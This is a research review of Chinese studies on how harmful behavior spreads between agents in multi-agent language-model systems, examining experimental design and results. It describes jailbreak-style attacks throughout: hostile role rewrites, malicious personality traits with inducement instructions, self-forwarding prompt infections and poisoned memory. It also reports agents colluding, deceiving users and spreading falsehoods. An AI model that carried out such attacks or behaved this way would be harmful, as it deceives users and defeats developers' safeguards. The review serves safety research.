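# Chinese studies of harmful behavior spreading through multi-agent language-model systems

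## What it means for harm to spread between agents

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that exchange messages or pass work to one another to complete a task. Each agent is a program that runs on a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT). It has a role, a memory and often some tools, and it acts over several steps instead of giving a single answer. Developers build these systems to write software or support medical diagnosis, and researchers use them to simulate social networks.

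Most safety work on language models concerns one model and one user. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests, and users sometimes find a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to produce the forbidden content anyway. In a multi-agent system, an agent can also receive harmful input from another agent. Since late 2023, research groups in China have studied this by corrupting one or more agents and recording how the unaltered ones behave. Researchers usually call the corrupted agents "malicious agents" and the rest "benign agents".

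Papers in this field often report that harm "spreads", a word that covers at least four different processes. Evidence for one of them is weak evidence for the others.

### A software company made of agents

*MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) simulates a software company with five agents. A user asks for a program, such as a small game. The Product Manager writes a requirements document, and the Architect turns it into a design that lists files, data structures and interfaces. The Project Manager divides the design into tasks, the Engineer writes the code, and the QA Engineer writes tests for it.

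The same language model can play all five roles. The system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any conversation begins, makes one copy a manager and another an engineer. In MetaGPT, these instructions give the agent a name, a goal and constraints. The agents communicate through a shared pool of documents. Each agent subscribes to the kinds of document its role needs, so the Architect reads the requirements and mostly ignores the test reports. An agent starts work once it has everything it depends on. Some agents have tools, so the Product Manager can search the web and the Engineer can run code. The Engineer also has a memory of earlier messages. When its code fails, it compares the error with those messages and with the design, then tries again, up to three times.

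An attacker can also get in through any of these parts, by rewriting a system prompt, planting a message, putting a false record into memory or tampering with what a tool returns. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent by almost the same list (model, role, memory, tools) and sorts attacks by the part they hit. The pattern of who can send messages to whom, which researchers call the topology, also matters. MetaGPT's topology is close to a straight line from requirements to tests, and its agents pass on finished documents. In other systems, one agent takes over another's unfinished work together with its history, which is called a handoff.

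Three more frameworks, meaning ready-made software for building groups of agents, recur in the Chinese studies. *CAMEL* (Li, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023), from King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia, pairs an agent that gives instructions with one that carries them out. *AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), by a team mostly at Microsoft Research, is a general toolkit for agents that converse, run code and ask humans for input. *ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which has Tsinghua University authors, sets up another software company of agents, which talk two at a time until they settle on a solution.

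Unlike MetaGPT, ChatDev has its agents keep the whole dialogue in memory within a phase of the work but passes only the agreed solutions to the next phase. A misleading argument during design therefore affects the programmers only if it has changed the design.

### Four processes under one word

If someone rewrites the company description that all five agents read so that it tells them to answer every request, however dangerous, all five may produce harmful material. The harm has not spread between them, just as five people who ate the same bad meal have not infected one another. In *Evil Geniuses*, Tian, Yang and colleagues (2023) gave ChatDev a shared description of this kind and attributed the harm that followed to a "domino effect" between agents, but harm that follows a shared instruction is not enough to establish such an effect. A harmful user request raises the same difficulty when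 every agent reads it, as in a group chat.

Now suppose that the attacker changes only the Architect. The Architect writes a design that sends customers' data to an outsider, and the Engineer, whose instructions are unchanged, writes the code. This is contagion, in which an agent adopts harmful behavior because of what another agent passed to it. Ju, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied contagion without hostile instructions in *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities*. They altered one agent's parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, so that it presented a false claim as true. In their scenario, the attacker wanted to turn the other agents in a shared chatroom into "new propagators" of the falsehood. Every agent, including the altered one, had a harmless system prompt, so wrong answers from the other agents could come only from the conversation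 or from their ordinary mistakes.

Contagion can stop after one step, since the Engineer may follow the Architect's plan and pass nothing on. Some attacks avoid this limit with a message that makes its recipients send it onward. In the software company, this would be a requirements document containing text that makes each agent reading it copy that text into its own output. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes three earlier examples. In Agent Smith, an image placed in one agent's memory spreads through a simulated population as the agents interact in pairs. Prompt Infection does the same with text. CORBA keeps the agents passing useless messages until their joint work stops, without causing any forbidden content. The important quantity for such attacks is the reproduction number, the average number of further agents that one affected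 agent affects. An outbreak can grow when this number is above one, as long as it reaches unaffected agents, and tends to die out when the number is below one.

In the remaining case, the attacker corrupts several agents from the start and they work together, as when the Engineer leaves a flaw in the code and the QA Engineer lets it through. Ren, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *When Autonomy Goes Rogue*, define such collusion as secret coordination that breaks the designer's rules and benefits the agents involved at the expense of others. Their simulated social network has 1,000 agents, of which 100 are malicious from the beginning. They measure harm by counting the 900 benign agents' interactions with the malicious agents' posts, including likes, reposts and favorable comments. A benign agent that reposts a false story helps spread it without joining the collusion, so the count measures how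 much benign agents engage with the malicious posts, but not whether any of them have begun to collude.

Surveys of the field classify the spread of harm somewhat differently. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, a survey led from Wuhan University, separate the propagation of malicious information from collective bias. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, a survey led from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, look for the point where the separation between agents first fails. They argue that in a safe system a message from another agent is one contribution among several, and that trouble starts when the recipient treats it as a trusted instruction. This account describes contagion and self-forwarding messages well but fits a corrupt company description badly, because the harmful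 text already has the authority of an instruction when it arrives.

### What an experiment has to hold fixed

Suppose the Engineer in the simulated company produces harmful code after someone has corrupted the Architect. To show that the harm came from the Architect, the experimenter has to run the simulation again with an uncorrupted Architect and keep everything else the same: the Engineer's system prompt and model, the user's request, the tools, the starting files, the topology and the number of rounds. Both versions need many runs, because a language model can answer the same input differently each time.

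Measuring spread depends on the scoring as much as the set-up. Most studies report an attack success rate, which can mean the share of trials that show the harmful behavior or the share of agents that do. If the Architect misbehaves in every trial and no other agent does, the rate is 100% by trials and 20% by agents, even though the harm has not spread. The score therefore has to exclude the Architect to measure spread.

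*NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) meets much of this standard. In its main experiment, one of six agents is an attacker that argues for wrong answers. The other five keep their original system prompts, and only their answers are scored. The agents answer once before they see any messages, then revise their answers in further rounds. When the six agents were connected in a ring and judged 153 factual statements, the benign agents' average accuracy fell from 93.86% in the first round to 78.17% in the tenth.

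A fall in accuracy after the first round suggests that harm has spread, but conversation changes agents' answers even when no agent lies. In the same experiments, on 113 mathematics problems with every agent connected to every other, the benign agents' accuracy rose from 87.08% to 89.56% over the first three rounds despite the attacker, then fell to 85.84%. Some of the early gain probably came from honest agents correcting one another. If so, the attacker did more damage than the difference between the first and last rounds indicates. Measuring that damage requires a comparison group without an attacker, run for the same number of rounds.

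Dividing work among agents can by itself raise or lower harm, so an experimenter who compares a corrupted group with a single agent, rather than with a clean group, will mix that effect up with contagion. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) found both effects. On OS-Harm, a set of harmful computer tasks, the harmful-task rate was 4.5% for a lone agent and 15.9% for a chain of agents. On the browser tasks of another test set, BrowserART, a fully connected group had a lower rate than the lone agent's 10.0%.

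Memory needs the same care, because if the Engineer and the QA Engineer both read one poisoned record, they have in effect received a shared instruction, even though every system prompt is clean. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* deals with this by fixing the roles and the topology and varying only what each agent can see, from private memory to memory shared by all agents.

The Engineer might also have written the harmful code for anyone who asked. Wu and colleagues test for this by comparing a direct harmful request with the same goal presented as work already in progress, keeping the model, starting state, tools and target the same. In the software company, the experimenter would give the Engineer the Architect's harmful demand as a user's request. If the Engineer complied just as often, the Architect would have done little more than pass the demand on. If it complied more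 often with the Architect's document, presenting the demand as a colleague's work would be part of the cause.

The most direct way to check whether harm spread from one agent to another is to cut the connection between them. Wang and colleagues do this as a defense, removing the outgoing connections of agents that their detector marks as suspicious. The same step could also serve as a control, but a MetaGPT agent waits until it has all the documents it depends on, so an Engineer that gets no design will stop working and therefore look safe. It would be better to replace the corrupt design with a clean one and see whether the harmful code disappears.

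Even a clean result of this kind covers only one step, from Architect to Engineer. To call it an outbreak, researchers would have to follow the harm from the Engineer to further agents, with the Architect no longer involved. Wu and colleagues state explicitly that their experiment measures a single step and does not demonstrate a cascade.

### The research groups and their dates

Another main study, *PsySafe* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), gave agents malicious personality traits. The table lists the main Chinese studies by the date of their first public version, with the institutions named in the papers.

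| Date | Institutions | Study | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Tsinghua University, Kuaishou, RealAI | Tian and colleagues | Hostile roles for a whole company of agents or for one member |
| January 2024 | Shanghai AI Laboratory, Dalian University of Technology, University of Science and Technology of China | Zhang and colleagues | Malicious personality traits |
| July 2024 | Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Baichuan | Ju and colleagues | False facts that one altered agent passes to others |
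| October 2024 | University of Science and Technology of China, Tongji University, Hong Kong Polytechnic University, Nanyang Technological University, Squirrel AI | Yu and colleagues | How topology changes the damage from an attacker |
| February 2025 | University of Science and Technology of China, Tongji University, Wuhan University, Shanghai University | Wang and colleagues | Finding corrupted agents and cutting them off |
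| July 2025 | Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Ren and colleagues | Collusion on simulated social and shopping platforms |
| September 2026 | Tencent Zhuque Lab | Wu and colleagues | Whether agents continue an unsafe plan they inherit |

The final versions of two of the studies were published well after these dates. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) posted *NetSafe* on 21 October 2024, and both it and *G-Safeguard* (2025) appeared in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in summer 2025.

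The groups overlap more than the table shows. Miao Yu, Shilong Wang, Guibin Zhang, Kun Wang and Yang Wang co-wrote both *NetSafe* and *G-Safeguard*, so the defense comes largely from the people who had described the attack. Jing Shao of the Shanghai AI Laboratory co-wrote both *PsySafe* and the collusion study. Agreement within either pair is therefore weaker support than agreement between papers with no shared authors.

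The models in these studies are also old, and far more capable ones have since replaced them. The main models were versions of GPT-3.5 for Tian and colleagues and for Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini for Yu and colleagues, and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, for Ren and colleagues. The percentages in these papers record how those particular models behaved. The experimental designs are less dated. Xu and colleagues, who rated how mature each branch of agent security had become, still placed the risks of interaction between agents among the largely exploratory branches in 2026.

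## PsySafe: giving agents malicious personality traits

If someone tells an agent that it has a cruel and deceitful personality, the agent may behave dangerously even when its task is harmless. Zhang and colleagues tested this on groups of agents. Their project, *PsySafe*, includes the attack, two measures of dangerous behavior, a personality test for agents and several defenses. They published the final version in August 2024.

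In the strongest results, all the agents in a group became dangerous at once. The attack text probably caused most of this directly, although one of the four frameworks shows signs of harmful behavior spreading between agents.

### The traits and how they enter

Zhang and colleagues took six dimensions of morality from psychology and described the dark side of each. The resulting character does not care about suffering, cheats, betrays its group, ignores authority, has no respect for life or the body, and wants to control other people. The attack uses all six traits together, so the results cannot show which of them cause the harmful behavior. *Persona Non Grata* (2026), a later safety study of language models with assigned personalities, can better separate the effects of individual traits because ten of its 25 personalities set one trait high or low and keep the other four moderate.

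Two jailbreak techniques reinforce the description of the agent's malicious traits. An "inducement instruction" pushes the agent to apply the traits in every reply. For dangerous tasks, the attack also includes an invented conversation that disguises the purpose of the request.

In an input attack, the text is added to the user's request. An attacker can also add it to system prompts, next to the ordinary job description, so that a planner with malicious traits still does its planning job. A combined attack does both. In some experiments, the researchers also repeated the input attack after every agent's turn.

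### Tasks, frameworks and models

The researchers assembled 859 tasks. The 200 safe ones, half of them programming tasks, come from CAMEL's data. The other 659 are dangerous requests from two existing collections, in 13 categories that range from malware (91 tasks) to legal opinions (30). "Dangerous" is a broad label here, since 93 of the requests are for legal opinions, financial advice or health consultation, and a plain answer to those may do no harm.

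The researchers ran the tasks in four frameworks. CAMEL had its usual pair of agents plus one that makes the user's request more specific. AutoGen had a Planner and an Assistant in a group chat. MetaGPT had its usual five roles, but the researchers judged only the documents from the first three, so the results exclude the Engineer's code. AutoGPT is an open-source program that works as a single autonomous agent. The researchers took two agents from its pipeline: a Goals Agent, which defines a role and a list of goals, and a Thought Agent, which plans how to reach them. The agents in CAMEL and AutoGen talked for three rounds, and those in MetaGPT and AutoGPT for one.

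Every agent ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, except when the researchers were comparing models. They compared models and versions of the attack using AutoGen and a smaller set of 60 safe and 65 dangerous tasks, so one task changes a result by roughly one and a half percentage points.

GPT-3.5 Turbo also judged whether each reply was dangerous. As a check, one human evaluator rated replies from the combined attack and found slightly more danger. On the smaller set's safe tasks, the evaluator judged that every agent acted dangerously in 55.0% of first rounds, compared with 50.0% by the model's count. These totals are close, but the evaluator and the model may have disagreed about individual replies. Zhang and colleagues recommend training a specialized judge.

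### Measuring danger

The process danger rate is the share of tasks in which at least one agent acts dangerously at some point. The joint danger rate is the share of tasks in which every agent acts dangerously in a given round. The appendix also defines process danger round by round, but the published results give a single figure per experiment. Here is an invented example with three agents and four tasks.

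| Task | Agents acting dangerously in round one | Agents acting dangerously in round two |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | None |
| B | First | First |
| C | First and second | First and second |
| D | All three | First and second |

At least one agent acts dangerously in each of tasks B, C and D, so the process danger rate is 75%. In round one, task D is the only task in which all three agents act dangerously, so the joint danger rate is 25%. In round two, the third agent refuses in task D and the joint rate drops to 0%, although the number of dangerous replies falls only from six to five.

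Neither rate was designed to measure contagion. Both include the agents that the researchers attacked, and both treat tasks B and C alike, even though in task C the harm may have spread from one agent to another. The joint rate also depends on group size. If each agent independently acted dangerously 70% of the time, the joint rate would be 49% for two agents and 34% for three. AutoGen, with two agents, would therefore have a higher joint rate than CAMEL, with three, even if their individual agents were equally dangerous.

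The personality test has 12 statements about tendencies such as manipulating others, lying, lacking remorse and wanting admiration. Zhang and colleagues adapted it from the Dirty Dozen, a short questionnaire that measures the "dark triad" of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy in people. For each statement the agent answers "not me" (1 point), "describes me somewhat" (5) or "definitely me" (9), so scores run from 12 to 108. Agents that had not been attacked averaged about 30, the equivalent of four or five "somewhat" answers and "not me" for the rest.

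### What the attacks did

The table gives the main results on all 859 tasks. Joint danger is measured in round one, and the personality score is the average on safe tasks.

| Framework | Attack | Safe tasks: process danger | Safe tasks: joint danger | Dangerous tasks: process danger | Dangerous tasks: joint danger | Personality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMEL | None | 5.6% | 0.0% | 16.0% | 0.3% | 29.99 |
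| CAMEL | Input | 94.9% | 2.0% | 85.2% | 5.5% | 41.10 |
| CAMEL | Input and traits | 98.0% | 40.3% | 96.8% | 32.3% | 76.61 |
| AutoGen | None | 2.0% | 0.0% | 31.2% | 2.5% | 32.95 |
| AutoGen | Input | 99.5% | 30.6% | 76.9% | 25.5% | 51.08 |
| AutoGen | Input and traits | 100.0% | 51.0% | 97.7% | 13.6% | 81.90 |
| MetaGPT | None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 14.7% | 2.3% | 33.64 |
| MetaGPT | Input | 2.6% | 0.0% | 51.7% | 16.3% | 60.10 |
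| MetaGPT | Input and traits | 57.0% | 2.1% | 80.8% | 33.4% | 79.91 |
| AutoGPT | None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.6% | 0.2% | 29.30 |
| AutoGPT | Input | 94.4% | 60.2% | 97.0% | 74.1% | 58.51 |
| AutoGPT | Input and traits | 94.9% | 66.8% | 95.3% | 73.6% | 88.10 |

When CAMEL agents worked on safe tasks, the input attack made at least one agent act dangerously in 94.9% of tasks (process danger), but all three did so in only 2.0% of first rounds (joint danger). Adding the traits to system prompts raised process danger only slightly, to 98.0%, but raised joint danger to 40.3%.

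Whether this jump has anything to do with contagion depends on which agents had the traits in their system prompts. *PsySafe* doesn't name those agents in its main text or appendix, but Zhang and colleagues report how much the average personality scores differ from agent to agent, which suggests an answer. Under the combined attack in CAMEL, the standard deviation was only 1.31, so all three agents scored close to 77. Under the input attack alone, it was 22.65 around an average of 41.10, about what three agents scoring roughly 70, 27 and 27 would produce. The input attack therefore seems to have changed one agent's personality and left the other two near normal, while the combined attack probably put the traits into all three.

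If so, the rise from 2.0% to 40.3% shows the effect of giving every agent the same bad instruction. The 2.0% is better evidence about contagion, because in CAMEL only the agent that rewrites the user's request receives the input attack directly, and the other two agents see what it wrote. Harm rarely spread to the whole group this way, though it may have reached one of the other two agents more often, which the joint rate would miss.

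Benign agents may resist a malicious partner the way models resist malicious users. In *The Company You Keep*, Henestrosa, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave several models messages from users who expressed dark-triad traits. All the models mostly corrected the user, although some also gave reinforcing or ambivalent replies.

AutoGen's 30.6% joint danger rate under the input attack is less informative than CAMEL's 2.0% about whether harmful behavior spreads between agents, because AutoGen's two agents share a group chat and can both read the attack text.

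The AutoGPT results come closest to showing contagion. The input attack alone produced 60.2% joint danger on safe tasks, nearly as much as the combined attack, yet the two agents' personality scores were far apart. The reported average and standard deviation (58.51 and 24.79) fit one agent scoring near 80 and the other between 34 and 41. An agent that described itself as fairly normal therefore seems to have acted dangerously in most tasks. An example in the appendix may explain how. The user asks for a web application that displays air quality data, and the Goals Agent, under attack, writes goals that include misleading its users. The Thought Agent then plans how to meet those goals. If only the Goals Agent was attacked, as seems likely, it passed on harmful work but not its personality.

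This would count as contagion, but of a kind that is easy to produce, because the Thought Agent receives the harmful goals as its own assignment. The researchers also did not test whether the Thought Agent would accept the same goals from an ordinary user.

MetaGPT resisted the input attack almost completely on safe tasks, with 2.6% process danger. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the fixed cycle of reasoning and acting that its agents follow. Its resistance was much weaker on dangerous tasks, where the same attack led to 51.7% process danger.

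In AutoGen, the combined attack caused 51.0% joint danger on safe tasks but only 13.6% on dangerous ones, and CAMEL showed a smaller difference in the same direction. According to the researchers, an openly harmful request triggers the model's trained refusals, while a harmless one lets the malicious personality take effect undetected. In MetaGPT and AutoGPT, however, joint danger was higher on dangerous tasks, so this explanation does not hold generally.

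### Personality or ordinary jailbreak?

The researchers removed parts of the attack one at a time, using AutoGen and the smaller set of tasks. On safe tasks, the full combined attack gave 100% process danger and 50.0% joint danger in round one. Without the inducement instruction, which pressed agents to apply their traits in every reply, process danger was still 85.0%, but joint danger fell to 1.6%. The traits were usually enough to make at least one agent dangerous, but both agents rarely became dangerous together without that instruction.

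Removing the traits instead cut process danger to 3.3%. But on a safe task the traits are the only harmful content in the attack, so this drop is limited evidence that personality itself matters. A fairer comparison would replace the personality with a blunt instruction to make every answer harmful. Zhang and colleagues did not run this comparison, so their results cannot show whether personality is a special weakness of agents or just another way to word a malicious instruction. They acknowledge that they do not know how the traits affect an agent or how far it identifies with them.

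The effect of where an attack enters is less simple than PsySafe suggests. The paper states that putting traits into system prompts significantly raises joint danger. On the safe tasks in the smaller set, however, that attack alone produced 16.6% joint danger in round one, well below the input attack's 38.3%, and overtook it only in round three (21.6% against 15.0%). Process danger was 100% for both attacks. If both agents did carry the traits, they still seldom misbehaved in the same round, which is another reason not to treat a low joint rate as proof that no harm spread.

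### Why joint danger fell in later rounds

Joint danger usually fell as the agents kept talking. Under the combined attack on all 200 safe tasks, AutoGen's rate fell from 51.0% in round one to 43.8% in round two and 41.3% in round three. CAMEL's fell from 40.3% to 27.0%, then rose slightly to 28.1%. Zhang and colleagues call this decline self-reflection and attribute it to dangerous content building up in the agents' memory until it triggers the model's safety training. In one CAMEL example, the assistant goes along with two harmful instructions in a task about identity theft and refuses the third.

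A late refusal doesn't show why the agent changed its behavior. The assigned personality may simply have worn off. *Persistent Personas* (2025) found that models with an assigned persona were initially more likely than ordinary models to follow harmful requests. As the conversation continued, they refused more of these requests and became more like the ordinary models.

Repeating the attack after every turn allows a rough comparison of the two explanations, because it should refresh a fading personality but also fills the memory with more dangerous content. On the smaller set's safe tasks, joint danger under the repeated combined attack went from 71.6% in round one to 61.6% and then back up to 73.3%, while without repeats it declined from 50.0% to 45.0%, which favors fading. On dangerous tasks, joint danger under the repeated attack fell from 44.6% to 3.1%, below the 21.5% that remained without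 repeats, which fits self-reflection better. The result is less clear when only the input attack is repeated on safe tasks, where joint danger was higher in every round than without repeats but still fell from 68.3% to 53.3%.

With some models, joint danger rose instead of falling. With Vicuna-13B, an open model, it rose from 76.6% to 90.0% on safe tasks and from 60.0% to 70.8% on dangerous ones. With a June 2023 version of GPT-4, it rose from 36.9% to 40.0% on dangerous tasks.

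Even the trend for GPT-3.5 Turbo reversed between versions of the paper. In the first version, Zhang and colleagues reported that joint danger on the smaller safe set rose from 38.0% to 41.6% over three rounds. In the final version, they reported a fall from 50.0% to 45.0% and didn't explain the change. With 60 tasks in the set, the rise amounts to about two more jointly dangerous tasks and the fall to three fewer. The results on all 200 safe tasks are more reliable, but in both sets a single refusal removes a task from the joint count.

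### What the personality score predicts

Across the four frameworks, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between an agent's personality score and whether its behavior was dangerous (0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one). They used this link in their "doctor" defense, which rewrites an agent's system prompt when its personality score is too high.

The correlation is hard to interpret because the test measures much the same traits that the attack assigns to the agent, such as deceiving people and not caring about them. A high score may mean only that the model has absorbed its instructions. The attack also makes behavior more dangerous, so any mixture of attacked and clean agents will show a correlation, even if the score doesn't predict behavior among the attacked ones. The researchers do not report a separate correlation for attacked agents.

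In some of the PsySafe results, agents' scores and behavior did not change together. In MetaGPT, the input attack raised the average score on safe tasks from 33.64 to 60.10, with almost no dangerous behavior. In AutoGen on dangerous tasks, the same attack barely changed the score, from 31.11 to 32.12, while process danger rose from 31.2% to 76.9%.

The comparison of ten models, all under the combined attack in AutoGen, is stronger evidence against the claim. The joint danger figures are again from round one, and the personality score is the average on safe tasks.

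| Model | Personality score | Safe tasks: process danger | Safe tasks: joint danger | Dangerous tasks: process danger | Dangerous tasks: joint danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 99.29 | 83.3% | 0.0% | 30.8% | 3.1% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 98.62 | 100.0% | 61.6% | 83.0% | 36.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 85.04 | 100.0% | 50.0% | 98.4% | 38.4% |
| Claude 2 | 53.0 | 73.3% | 13.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
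| Gemini Pro | 97.43 | 95.0% | 41.7% | 86.1% | 50.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 69.99 | 35.0% | 5.0% | 67.7% | 13.8% |
| Llama 2 13B | 103.27 | 63.3% | 6.6% | 90.8% | 21.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 100.01 | 93.3% | 20.0% | 64.6% | 6.2% |
| Vicuna-13B | 107.44 | 98.3% | 76.6% | 86.1% | 60.0% |
| InternLM-20B | 100.57 | 78.3% | 3.3% | 58.4% | 1.5% |

GPT-4 Turbo had a personality score of 99 out of 108, yet its two agents never both acted dangerously on a safe task (joint danger) in any of the three rounds. At least one of them did something dangerous (process danger) in 83.3% of those tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a lower score but was more dangerous on both measures. Across the ten models, the rank correlation between personality score and danger on safe tasks is about 0.07 for joint danger and 0.11 for process danger. The sample is small, and Claude 2 needed an extra jailbreak before the attack worked, but these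 figures do not support using the score to compare the safety of different models. The score may still help distinguish an attacked agent from a clean one when both run on the same model.

Later research on language models' self-reports also gives reason for doubt. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found weak or absent links between models' self-reported traits and their risk-taking and flattering agreement with the user, although research on people suggests there should be links. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that self-reports from 25 models often failed to predict how the models ranked in actual behavior.

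Self-reports can predict behavior better under narrow conditions. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), models' self-reports predicted their behavior about as well as people's stated intentions predict theirs, when the questions were fine-grained and asked in the same session as the behavior. A standard questionnaire about broad personality traits did far worse under the same conditions. PsySafe's 12 general statements look more like that questionnaire. Zhang and colleagues concede that their test is immature and that an agent with a safe score can still act dangerously.

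### Model size

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that, among open models, larger ones are riskier because they follow malicious traits more faithfully. Meta's open Llama 2 models allow a fairly clean comparison because they come in three sizes. On safe tasks, process danger rises with size, from 35.0% to 63.3% to 93.3%. On dangerous tasks, it goes from 67.7% to 90.8% to 64.6%, so the largest model has the lowest rate. The 13B model also has a higher personality score than the 70B one, which does not fit their explanation well. Vicuna-13B produced far more joint danger than Llama 2 70B on both kinds of task, so differences in training probably matter more than size here.

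One possible reason for the split is that larger models are better both at following malicious instructions and at recognizing harmful requests. On safe tasks, the request itself contains nothing harmful to recognize. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) offers some support, reporting that among agents that operate a computer, larger models tended to complete more of the harmful tasks when the user's instructions looked harmless.

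### One malicious personality among five agents

Nobody appears to have published a direct repeat of PsySafe's experiments on models from 2025 or 2026. The nearest later study, *MedSentry* (Chen, Zhen and colleagues, 2025), comes from Nanjing University and partner institutions and uses GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Unlike in PsySafe, only one agent in the group has a malicious personality, a difference that matters for contagion.

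Chen and colleagues had groups of five agents answer medical questions that were all disguised harmful requests, such as attempts to obtain dangerous treatment advice. They then replaced one agent at random with a "dark-personality" agent that invented citations, fabricated evidence and pretended that experts agreed with it. Another model graded the results against the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics. After one round of discussion, replacing the agent lowered the average grade for complete answers by 2.7% to 9.6%, depending on how the agents were connected.

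These drops are small, and part of each may not be contagion. In two of the four arrangements, the grade covered the whole discussion, including the malicious agent's own messages. Where a leader collected the other agents' views and gave a verdict, the grade covered only the verdict. A decline there means that the malicious agent influenced another agent, except in any runs where it had replaced the leader. That decline was 3.6% after one round of discussion and 18.7% after three.

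In this arrangement, more conversation led to worse results, whereas in PsySafe the joint danger rate usually fell over three rounds. Both findings can be true because PsySafe's joint rate falls as soon as one agent refuses, while a leader who keeps listening to a persuasive liar can give a worse verdict even if every other agent stays honest.

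## Hostile roles and the influence of senior agents

An attacker can also corrupt an agent by changing its role. In November 2023, two months before PsySafe, Tian and colleagues rewrote the roles in a simulated company so that each agent kept its function but would also comply with harmful requests. They concluded that groups of agents are more dangerous than single models, that senior agents do the most damage, and that one corrupted agent can set off a chain reaction that corrupts the others.

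Some of the results suggest that one agent influenced others. The evidence that seniority gave agents more influence is weaker, because the senior agents in the main test also worked first, which could explain the effect. In later studies of the same simulated company, attacks on its most senior agents had almost no effect.

### Rewriting a role

Evil Geniuses is itself a team of three agents. A writer takes an existing role description and makes it hostile while keeping the role's specialty. A suitability checker judges whether the new description still fits the role, and a tester tries it on a harmful question. If the description fails either check, the writer revises it.

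The suitability check matters because an agent that stops acting like a product chief may disrupt the company's work before any harm gets through. Without the checker, the share of harmful questions that ChatDev did not refuse fell from 93.06% to 76.39%. *MASTER* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study from Zhejiang University, found that information about the agents' roles did not raise the success rate of a different attack, which enters through the user's tasks. After eight rounds, that attack succeeded 96.4% of the time with the information and 99.5% without it. The information mainly made the harmful output fit each agent's job better.

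A system-level attack rewrites the description of the whole company, which every agent reads, while an agent-level attack rewrites individual roles. Tian and colleagues tested CAMEL, MetaGPT and ChatDev, mostly with GPT-3.5. Their most detailed results come from 72 harmful questions in 12 categories, so each question accounts for about 1.4 percentage points.

They measured success in three ways:

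- The no-refusal rate is the share of questions that the agents did not explicitly decline, so even a vague or useless answer counts.
- The partly harmful rate is the share of answers that contained some harmful behavior.
- The fully harmful rate is the share of answers that set out the harmful behavior in full.

### Does harm grow with the number of agents?

To study group size, the researchers used a simpler attack. They wrote a company description by hand that instructed all staff to answer every request, and tested it on the 72 questions.

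| System | Agents | Model | No refusal | Partly harmful | Fully harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1 | GPT-3.5 | 88.89% | 41.67% | 15.28% |
| CAMEL | 2 | GPT-3.5 | 94.44% | 34.72% | 29.17% |
| MetaGPT | 5 | GPT-3.5 | 98.61% | 47.22% | 31.94% |
| ChatDev | 7 | GPT-3.5 | 98.61% | 51.38% | 40.28% |
| Single model | 1 | GPT-4 | 61.11% | 30.55% | 20.83% |
| ChatDev | 7 | GPT-4 | 87.50% | 43.06% | 38.89% |

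With GPT-3.5, the single model gave fully harmful answers to 11 questions and ChatDev gave them to 29. With GPT-4, the count rose from 15 to 28. But the framework also changed whenever the number of agents did. ChatDev's agents produce programs and manuals, which may give fuller answers than a chat does, regardless of the number of agents. More than half of the GPT-3.5 increase came between the single model and CAMEL's two agents. Going from two agents to MetaGPT's five added only two questions.

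Attacks on groups also had ten steps to succeed, compared with five for attacks on single models. A content filter further complicates the GPT-4 results, since it caused most of that model's missing answers. Tian and colleagues noticed that programs and documents written by several agents could get past this filter, so some of ChatDev's higher score may be due to the format of its output.

*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) raises the same objection to research on hierarchy, that comparing whole frameworks doesn't separate the effect of hierarchy from those of prompts, roles and tools. Adding agents to a single team is a fairer test of group size. *Analyzing Code Injection Attacks on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Development* (2025) did this by comparing a coder alone, a coder with a tester, and a coder with a reviewer and a tester. The team of three resisted code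 injection best, so extra agents can reduce harm if their job is to check the work.

Even a fair comparison of group sizes would not have shown contagion here, because every agent read the hostile description.

### Which corrupted role does the most damage?

Tian and colleagues then used Evil Geniuses to corrupt one role or one phase of ChatDev's work at a time.

| Corrupted part | Scope of attack | No refusal | Partly harmful | Fully harmful |
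|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief product officer | One role | 80.56% | 34.72% | 20.83% |
| Chief executive | One role | 75.00% | 29.17% | 16.67% |
| Chief technology officer | One role | 68.06% | 26.39% | 18.06% |
| Programmer | One role | 6.94% | 4.17% | 1.39% |
| Reviewer | One role | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Design | One phase | 90.28% | 48.61% | 34.72% |
| Coding | One phase | 73.61% | 37.50% | 23.61% |
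| Testing | One phase | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Documentation | One phase | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Company description | All agents | 97.22% | 54.17% | 43.06% |

The researchers concluded that an agent's influence is directly proportional to its rank, because senior agents direct the others. The results do not quite fit that conclusion, since the product chief did more damage than the chief executive on all three measures. The large difference in damage was between the three chiefs and the two agents that carry out the work.

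The chiefs also act before the reviewer. ChatDev designs a program, then codes, tests and documents it, and Tian and colleagues acknowledge that corrupting an earlier phase can affect more of the later work. In these tests, the user's question was also openly harmful, so chiefs with their original roles could refuse it before the reviewer had anything to review. The reviewer's 0% may therefore reflect the chiefs' refusals and be a poor measure of a reviewer's influence.

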